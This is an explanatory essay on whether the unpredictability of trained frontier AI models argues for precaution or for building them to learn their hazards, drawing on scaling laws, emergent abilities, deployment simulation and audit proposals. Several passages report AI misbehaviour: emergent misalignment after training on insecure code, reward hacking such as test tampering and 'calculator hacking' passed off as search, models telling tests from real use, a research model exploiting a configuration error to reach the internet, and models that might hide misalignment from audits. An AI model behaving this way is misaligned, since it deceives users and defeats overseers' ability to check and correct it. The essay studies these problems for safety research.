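# Does the unpredictability of trained AI models call for caution, or for building them to find out?

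## How AI models are trained, and what the dispute is about

Companies train large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, on data instead of programming them line by line. As a result, nobody, including the companies, can fully predict what a new model will do before it exists. Some people conclude that the way to learn about a model's hazards is to build it, test it and correct what goes wrong. Others conclude that nobody should build it until people know more. A hazard here is a property or behaviour that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or a habit of getting round the limits that the model's operators set. The dispute is mainly about frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

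### From data to a working model

A programmer writes the instructions that an ordinary program follows, and can look for the faulty line when the program goes wrong. A large AI model has no such lines because it is a network of simple processing units, in which the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The training process, rather than a person, sets these weights, and leading models have billions or trillions of them.

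Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer has the network predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, often with images and sound. Given the passage "the boat sank because its hull was", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more likely, and repeats this with other passages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that continues text well. Nobody listed in advance what it should learn, but it has also picked up grammar, a great many facts and some ability to program, because these all help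 with prediction.

Developers then refine the base model, partly by training it on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the training process rewards the model for certain outcomes. Sometimes people judge the answers, and the process rewards the kind they prefer. Sometimes a computer checks them, for example by running a set of tests on a program the model was asked to repair. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like those that pass more likely. Because the reward depends only on passing, an attempt that fixes the fault and one that tampers with the tests earn the same reward, unless somebody thought to check for tampering. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a general problem, in which the mathematical objective captures only part of what the developers want.

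Developers can also reward conduct directly, usually by having another AI score the model's actions against written principles. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models this way. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it relies on the situations that training happened to cover. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and compares studying a finished model to neuroscience, where researchers can make out small mechanisms but still cannot fully describe what the whole does. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

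They are also very expensive experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few outside scientists could repeat the work, so the builder of a frontier model is the first to learn from it.

### Four decisions

"Building" covers four decisions: starting a training run, testing the result, using the model inside the company, and releasing it. A developer can approve one without approving the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, places a safety review between research, internal use and external release.

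Before a run starts, the developer knows the data, the amount of computing power and the record of earlier models. The run then shows how well the model predicts and, once RL begins, what tricks it learns. During pre-training hardly anyone outside the company is at risk, since the network only processes text. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives this danger as one reason to intervene before training. RL puts more people at risk, because a model at that stage may run programs and use tools, and with a flaw in its containment it could reach systems outside. In September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.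 OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection. Companies sometimes postpone a run. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

A pause of this kind leaves time for a hazard review, in which people with the power to stop a decision examine the serious harm it could do before it takes effect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues. Several senior managers would review them, each with a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The company wants these documents to grow into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough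 for a stated use. It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A review can come before any of the four decisions, but reviewers have the least evidence before training, because the model does not exist yet and they must reason from earlier models and the strength of the containment.

Testing shows how a finished model responds to prompts. Developers give it standard sets of problems and have red teams, people who play the attacker, look for ways to make it misbehave. Testing can show that a hazard is present far more easily than that it is absent. Researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense, as Bengio and colleagues report. Models also now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result may not show how a model behaves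 outside the test. Few people are at risk while the model stays in a closed environment, but outsiders are at risk as well if it gets out or if the test includes a live connection.

Next the company's own staff put the model to work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment, and according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) it lasts for weeks or months before a possible release. Daily use can show how the model handles long tasks, with real files and permissions, in situations that nobody designed, which a short test does not. Harm can affect the company's own systems first. It can also affect later models, because developers use one model to generate training data for another or to grade its answers. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI's guidelines therefore ask that developers be able to trace every such use of a model that turns out to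 be misaligned, meaning that it acts against its makers' intentions.

The public usually learns little about how developers use AI models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that outside scrutiny often brings a fix when a released product shows a fault, but that internal use lacks this check. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules or codes under which frontier developers must report on the risks of internal use. However, the same paper finds the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" so unclear that some systems in practical use could escape these requirements.

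Once a model is released, the public starts using it in ways its testers did not try. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and no test team can match the variety of their uses or the malice of some users. Standard tests can miss many of the problems that result. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. After release, the risk falls on users and on people who never used the model, such as the victims of faked intimate images.

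Much depends on how a company releases a model. The company can alter or switch off a model that runs on its own machines. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall the copies, so publication is irreversible even when it causes no harm. Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo, such as death, or harm that removes the ability to correct the decision that caused it, as permanently losing control of a model would.

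### One premise, two conclusions

Both sides of the dispute, the AI companies and their critics, agree that nobody can fully foresee the hazards of a frontier model before it exists.

One conclusion is that developers should build to find out, meaning they should train, use or release a model partly to learn what hazards it has. If some hazards appear only in larger models, somebody has to build a larger model to find them, under controlled conditions and in steps small enough that people can still fix each problem when it appears. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* both make similar arguments.

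The other conclusion is precaution, which means holding back an action with possibly grave effects until there is evidence that it is safe enough. People can't know that a model is safe if they can't predict what it will do, and some of the possible harms are too grave to risk just to learn whether they are real. Tests on a finished model come too late for hazards that arise during training, and they may miss others. CFG therefore proposes that governments require safety guarantees before development starts, a position close to the precautionary principle in environmental policy.

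Pachocki works for a company that builds frontier models, yet he cites the difficulty of understanding them as one reason for "extreme caution" and for voluntary slowdowns across the industry, so the dispute is not simply between companies and critics.

Not knowing how a trained model will behave does not by itself justify either caution or building it to find out. A traveller at a market stall can sensibly taste a little of an unfamiliar food, because the likely worst is an unpleasant hour, the traveller is the one who suffers it, and a crumb is a fair guide to the whole dish. A chemist who finds an unlabelled bottle in a laboratory cupboard knows just as little about what is inside, but would be mad to taste it, because a drop might kill and the laboratory can analyse the liquid without anybody drinking it.

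Part of the difference is where information comes from. The chemist can rely on an analysis. People dispute whether smaller models, theory or closer study of existing models could provide an equivalent for AI. The more information these sources provide, the weaker the case for building to find out. But if building is the only way to learn, waiting until people know more means never building, and defenders of precaution have to say so or name the evidence they are waiting for.

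It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. Building to find out relies on correcting mistakes, so it assumes that someone will still be able to correct them. Precaution assumes that some mistakes could not be corrected, and that this is a serious possibility for the model in question. The mere possibility of catastrophe would rule out the market food as well, since any unfamiliar food might conceivably be deadly.

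The dispute is also about how far lessons from one model hold for a more capable one. A series of small trials builds up real knowledge if they do hold, but builds confidence and little knowledge if serious problems appear only in later models. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future ones.

Finally, the traveller who eats the food bears the consequences. By contrast, a developer who trains or releases a model gets the knowledge and the revenue, while much of the possible harm falls on people who had no say. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason companies may invest too little in safety. Holding back can also harm people who had no say, such as patients who would have benefited from a treatment that a better model helped to find, or the public if a less careful competitor builds such a model first. Who would be harmed therefore matters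 to both the case for caution and the case for building. It also affects who should carry the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence that building is safe or that it is dangerous.

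## What can and cannot be predicted before a model is trained

Both sides of the dispute accept that nobody can fully foresee a model's hazards before it exists. People can forecast a model's overall performance quite well, but they are worse at predicting particular abilities, such as finding security holes in software. They are worse still at predicting dispositions, meaning a model's tendencies when it has a choice, such as deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions. How often a model will misbehave in real use also depends on what people ask of it.

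"We cannot know until we train it" is a claim only about what people can know before training. They often still do not know afterwards, although the claim is easily read as a promise that they will.

### Overall performance

During pre-training, developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

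Average loss falls very regularly as models grow, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, write a simple version of it as

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is a negative number. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^α. A developer can therefore train several small models, work out c and α from their losses, and calculate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, report only tiny deviations from such a law over several orders of magnitude, as long as the developer increases data and computing power in proportion to size. They argue that this regularity makes large runs a less risky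 investment, because a company can compare the cost of a result with its value in advance.

Loss itself matters little outside the company, but models with a lower loss also tend to do better on most tasks, so average ability has followed a fairly steady line as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 analysis, it estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so extending the line would have come close to predicting the later score.

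Such trends can change, though. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before it, so a forecaster who extended the trend early in 2024 would have greatly underestimated later progress. An average score also leaves out most of what matters for safety. For example, two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they write malicious software.

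### Particular abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that individual skills did not follow the smooth curve. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The researchers compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a given day. Any one skill is a small part of everything the model predicts, so it can change quickly while the total changes slowly. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

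A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined the phenomenon. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of cases. One was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that a different network design might help. Google then trained a larger network of much the same design, with 540 billion weights, and it did better than chance, so the change GPT-3's developers had suggested turned out not to be necessary.

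Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. To illustrate, suppose that the loss obeys the scaling law above, with invented values of 100 million for c and −0.5 for α, and that a task's answer is ten tokens long. A model with a loss of L per token gets any one token right with probability e^(−L). If the tokens are independent, it gets all ten right with probability e^(−10L).

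| Weights | Loss per token | Average tokens right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 3.7 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 0.32 | 7.3 | 4% |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.03 | 9.7 | 73% |

If the researcher gives credit for each correct token, scores rise steadily with model size, by less each time. If the researcher gives credit only for a perfect answer, the smallest model succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, which would score zero on any ordinary test. The ability then seems to appear suddenly in larger models, although the underlying change is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent gives curves much like the published ones.

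"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei's group had marked in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two ways of scoring, both all-or-nothing. Scoring GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens made the jumps disappear. Keeping the strict scoring but asking many more questions showed that even the small models were slightly better than chance.

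Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual gains, but they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation of sudden jumps. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) add that partial credit can also mislead. A model that answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as French-to-English translation, where scores jumped even with partial credit.

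For hazards, the strict score is often the one that matters. A program for breaking into a computer is useless to an attacker until every step works, so a sudden rise in complete successes makes a model suddenly more dangerous, even if it improved smoothly at each step. Still, Schaeffer's argument offers some hope of forecasting the rise. If evaluators measure how often small models get each step right, they can estimate when a larger model will start to get them all right. They can do this only if they have thought of the ability, have a test for it, and have enough models of different sizes.

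Du and colleagues later trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two broad knowledge tests began to climb only once the loss fell below a certain threshold, even when answers were scored with partial credit. Once a threshold is known, the scaling law gives the size at which a model will cross it, but Du's group found the thresholds by training models past them.

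*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), by the "mirage" paper's team and others, found that smooth scoring does not bring predictability back. It studied multiple-choice tests on five families of fairly small models. In one test, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer tracked computing power closely on about 90% of the questions. When that probability was measured relative to the wrong options on offer, only about 40% of the questions still showed a close match. The model's choice depends on how much probability goes to a few particular wrong answers, and that amount fluctuates as models grow.

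Chance also affects which abilities a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of tiny networks on addition, varying only the random seed within each size. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some networks could add numbers longer than any they had seen in training and others mostly could not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one network at each size, so they see a jump whenever one run falls in the failing group and the next in the successful one. The two groups remained when Zhao's team measured loss instead of accuracy, and they also appeared when the team reset part of a small commercial-grade language model and retrained it 80 times. Nobody can afford the hundreds of runs needed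 to check whether this holds for frontier models. If it does, even the best theory could predict some abilities only as probabilities.

The question is still open in 2026. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared several thousand published models on twelve tests and found no sharp jumps, although gains became erratic beyond a certain size. Berti and colleagues also report that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that researchers cannot tell from a curve of scores, smooth or abrupt, whether an ability is emergent, and would have to find the mechanism inside the model that produces it. The answer hardly affects the premise of the dispute, that trained models are unpredictable. A curve that looks smooth in hindsight helps a developer only if somebody measured the right thing as models grew, and nobody has shown that they can do this reliably for the abilities that would be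 most dangerous.

Some of a model's abilities can remain unknown even after training. Ganguli and colleagues stress that a model accepts any input, so its makers may not know it has a skill until somebody asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found ways to make it discuss any topic. Wei and colleagues describe prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which improved results on word problems only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. People had to invent that technique before they could see what such models could do.

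### Dispositions

Larger models generally score higher on tests of ability, but dispositions do not change in a consistent direction with size. Whether a model deceives people or respects its limits seems to depend on details of its training that look harmless to the people who choose them.

The best-known example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The team took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the model open questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a control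 experiment, the assistant supplied the same flawed code but deceived nobody, because the user had asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become misaligned.

According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse directly harmful requests while giving worse answers to open questions. A developer who tested only for refusals could therefore miss the problem. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user tricks a model into dropping its refusals.

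Before publication, the researchers also asked other experts what they expected, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts found the result highly unexpected. This is unusually good evidence about the limits of prediction because the experts were asked beforehand, and scientists often feel in hindsight that they could have guessed a result. But the survey covered only one result, which the researchers presumably chose because it had surprised them too. Experts might do better on a fair sample of questions.

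Turner's team has since produced the effect by training models from three openly published families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. So an effect that surprised the field in 2025 was partly predictable a year later, at least for models that already existed.

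The case therefore gives each side only partial support. It shows that specialists can fail to foresee a serious change in behaviour after a small change in training, which counts against anyone who claims to know what the next model will be like. But discovering this took an experiment with only a modest amount of extra training on an existing model, not a more powerful one, and the effect then appeared in smaller models as well. The experiment could have been run years earlier.

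### Behaviour in real use

Once a model exists, developers can try to forecast what it will do after release. This is difficult mainly because a test might include a few thousand requests, while the released model may handle billions, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still happen every day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how often each request in a small sample would produce a harmful behaviour if it were sent many times. For most requests the probability is minute, but for a few it is much higher. The highest probability rises with the number of requests, regularly enough that the researchers could fit a curve to the extreme values in the sample and extend it to a much larger number of requests. They forecast behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals at up to about a thousand times the number of requests they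 had tested. The method requires the evaluator to name the behaviour beforehand and later users to send requests broadly like those in the sample.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations between users and its current model, removes identifying details, deletes the model's last reply and has the new model write a reply instead. Automated graders then count instances of known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit searches for new kinds. After release, the company repeats the count on the new model's real conversations and compares the two counts.

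In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had adjusted the method after the model came out. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right for 7 of the 13.

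Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than this simpler forecast. Many rates had barely changed, and the simulation did better only where they had changed more, with a smaller error in 8 of 11 such cases. Those cases matter most, but the sample is small.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software and the real software, and engineers can probably reduce those differences.

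The method is also harder for a model to detect than ordinary tests are. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It identified nearly every traditional test, but labelled about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. This reduces the worry that a model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested.

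The method has serious limits, though. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week sent one message, a behaviour at that rate would occur 3,500 times a week. Old conversations cannot show how people will use a new tool or a much more capable model, and the method was tested on four closely related models. The graders also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not remain an accurate account of how it reaches its answers. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the work because OpenAI holds the conversations. When the team used 100,000 publicly available conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though the estimates would still be useful to an outside auditor.

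The simulation therefore reduces the need to release a model to learn about common kinds of misbehaviour. But it requires a finished model, so it cannot inform the decision to train one. It is also weakest on rare and catastrophic failures, which worry advocates of precaution most.

### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

A distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 helps to separate the different ways these forecasts fail. He reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as they do with dice, and used "uncertainty" for cases where they can name an outcome but have no sound basis for a probability. People now add a third category, "unknown unknowns", for outcomes that nobody has thought of.

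Calculator hacking has been in all of these conditions within a short time. Before it appeared in GPT-5.1, it was an unknown unknown, since nobody had it on a list of things to test for. Once OpenAI had described it, people could ask how common it would be in the next model, but they had little idea. Deployment Simulation then estimated a rate, which made the behaviour something like a risk, though the estimate was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught the behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released, but this finding was retrospective and covers a single, fairly common behaviour.

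Even before training, loss and average ability are close to risks in Knight's sense, meaning that their probabilities can be estimated. A dangerous ability that people have already named, such as skill at designing weapons, is an uncertainty, because people know what to look for but not which model will first have it. Nobody can assign a probability to an unknown unknown, or say how many there are. Developers can only search more widely, and finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the search was wide.

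### Foreseen in kind and foreseen in detail

Calculator hacking is, however, an instance of reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described nine years before GPT-5.1. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to earn its reward without doing what its designers wanted. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own camera. People had foreseen this kind of hazard for years, but nobody had predicted which model would do it, with which tool, or how often.

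Most hazards discussed so far could be predicted in kind but not in detail. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that harmful abilities might appear abruptly, but they could not say which ones or when. Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Researchers had long worried that training might give a model bad aims, but hardly anybody seems to have expected training on insecure code to do it. Whether a hazard was predicted in kind depends on how broadly one describes it. "The model might do something harmful" covers every case but is too vague to be useful, so a forecast in kind should count only if people can tell from it what to guard against.

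A developer who expects reward hacking can check whether the model has tampered with its tests, keep the grading program out of its reach and watch for suspiciously easy successes, without knowing what trick the model will find. Knowing what kind of failure to expect is often enough to limit the damage. To fix the problem, engineers need details, which they usually get by studying a model that has already misbehaved.

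### What is left of the premise

Before a model is trained, people can forecast its loss closely and its average ability fairly well, and they can name many of the kinds of hazard it is likely to pose. The claim that "we cannot know until we train it" is therefore false if it means that nothing useful can be known beforehand. It is also false, or at least overstated, to say that training will provide the answer. A trained model can be tested, but some abilities and dispositions are discovered only when somebody invents the right prompt or after millions of people have used the model.

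Before a more capable model exists, nobody can reliably predict in detail which dangerous abilities and dispositions it will have or how often they will appear. People will learn some of these details only by working with that model. It is unclear how many, because researchers can learn others more cheaply from existing models, as they did with emergent misalignment. Developers give this ignorance as a reason to train larger models, but anyone who does so has to show that they cannot learn what they want to know from smaller or existing models. Waiting teaches people something only if somebody studies those models in the meantime.

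## The argument for building models to find out

People who want to build frontier models in order to learn about their hazards start from the fact that nobody can predict those hazards in detail. They also have to claim something about what building teaches, what it risks and what else people could do. Nobody has published the argument in exactly this form, but written out in full it has five premises:

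1. People cannot foresee a model's hazards well enough by reasoning about it.
2. They discover the hazards only by working with real models.
3. Early failures are small and visible, and people can correct them.
4. What people learn from one model holds for the next, more capable one.
5. Nobody can get the same knowledge more cheaply.

If all of these are true, developers should build more capable models in steps, study each one, and fix what goes wrong before the next step. Anthropic, OpenAI and some writers outside the companies have each defended parts of this argument, but they do not all mean the same thing by "building".

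### Theory and experiment

Anthropic made the best-known case for experiment in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It argued that scientists and engineers seldom make fast progress without close contact with what they study. Because there are so many possible AI systems, ways for them to fail and possible remedies, it said, people who work "from the armchair alone" will work on problems that never arise and miss others that do. Anthropic still wanted theoretical work, but thought that good experiments usually improve it.

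Theory can anticipate some problems, since researchers described reward hacking years before calculator hacking appeared. But to learn whether a particular change in training will stop a model from cheating, an engineer has to train a model with that change and test it.

Laboratory experiments can mislead too, so some people think that studying real models has to include seeing how they perform in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, gives an example. The software company Epic made a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a warning is of little use after that.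 Reading the list of inputs might have revealed the flaw, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with many inputs.

A more serious difficulty is that people learn about a hazard by working with a model only if the hazard shows itself. Anthropic discussed this problem in 2023 by describing three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods already come close to making advanced AI safe, and the main remaining risks are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario was true, and made finding out one of its main aims. In the intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful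 systems and spread those methods. In the pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety methods fail and try to persuade the world to stop building such systems.

However, Anthropic also wrote that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If today's models behave equally well in both worlds, their good behaviour is no evidence for either, however many are tested. Anthropic's answer was to look for warning signs, such as deception and power-seeking, and to act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until there is enough evidence against it. That rule is sensible, but it is closer to precaution than to building to find out, because it requires positive evidence of safety, not just an absence of trouble.

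### Failures that people can catch and fix

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of how correction would work. Bowman thinks researchers probably will not understand alignment in time to predict whether a given training method will produce an aligned model, so he proposes that developers concentrate on catching misalignment and fixing it.

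The developer trains a model in the ordinary way. At several points during training, auditors examine it with many separate methods, such as reading its internal representations or trying to provoke it into misbehaving. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training data and records, go back to a point before the cause took effect, change the training and try again, until they find no more warning signs. The developer then starts to use the model but keeps monitoring it, and retrains it if new signs appear. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes its plans and explains why alignment looks so hard. Bowman gives a small example from practice, in which tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on programming tasks, and Anthropic partly reduced it by adjusting the training.

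The plan works only if developers reach a model without warning signs after a reasonable number of rounds, and if such a model is very likely to be aligned. The main reason to doubt the second condition, which Bowman acknowledges, is that retraining a model whenever it fails an audit also selects for models that pass audits, and a dangerous model might be among them.

Suppose, for illustration, that auditors miss 5% of dangerously misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If one training attempt in ten produces a dangerous model, about 0.6% of the models that pass are dangerous. If nine in ten do, 31% of those that pass are dangerous, although the audit is just as good. A developer who has had to retrain many times has reason to think that training usually goes wrong, and so should put less trust in the model that finally passes. Retraining could also teach a model to hide signs of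 misalignment, and the auditors would then miss more than 5%.

Bowman replies that developers should use many different methods. If six methods each miss 30% of dangerous models, and their misses are independent, only about one dangerous model in 1,400 gets past all six. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent methods could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without spoiling them, while a developer with two or three could fail after a handful of rounds. But the misses may not be independent, because a model that can tell when somebody is testing it might get past all six methods for the same reason. Bowman wants researchers to check for this by building deliberately misaligned models and trying to get them past the methods, although he concedes that failing to do so would be only indirect evidence of safety.

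*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists bumpers in Anthropic's public agenda, and in January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. That supports Bowman's view that auditors can detect misalignment, but a model that concealed its sabotage would be a much harder test. Bowman wrote the bumpers plan for early forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as a person. He expects the plan to become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people, and hopes that AI systems able to do research as well as human experts will have found something better by then.

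The idea that people become safer by making mistakes and correcting them is much older than this dispute. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended it in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers as they appear and recovering from them. He objected to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee that it is harmless. Most things both harm and protect people, so banning whatever might hurt somebody also removes protection. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. For other dangers, he thought people should keep the means to respond to whatever comes.

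By that standard, ignorance about AI looks like a reason for resilience. But Wildavsky had in mind many small trials by independent people, so that each mistake hurts few of them and everyone else can learn from it. By contrast, only a few companies can afford to build a frontier AI model, and a vast number of people may soon be using it. His argument therefore supports many modest experiments better than it supports one enormous training run.

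Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea of resilience to AI. They follow the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who sorted ways of governing new technology into risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which come after it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because the risks are so hard to work out before a system is in use. Their version of resilience aims to limit the damage when something goes wrong, but it still requires work in advance, such as early-warning systems, rules for reporting incidents, and AI tools for the people who defend computer networks.

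They also expect early failures to stay small, because organisations seldom trust a new system with important decisions until it has done well with minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Engineers improved driverless cars in this way, letting them drive in somewhat harder conditions, collecting data, improving the cars and repeating the process. This took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

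The car example also shows that the premise requires somebody to keep each round small, even when a faster competitor does not. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made the opposite complaint about OpenAI. He said in *Fortune* that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful behaviour before the company has dealt with it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Gradual release also does not help with a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

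### Lessons that hold for the next model

Correcting one model makes the next one safer only if they fail in similar ways. OpenAI based its 2025 case on this premise in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasted two views of progress. On the discontinuous view, AI at some moment jumps from solving toy problems to changing the world, so people should treat weak systems with more caution than their abilities deserve, mainly as practice. On the continuous view, AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second, on which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It had therefore adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to growing groups of users and using what goes wrong to make the next model safer.

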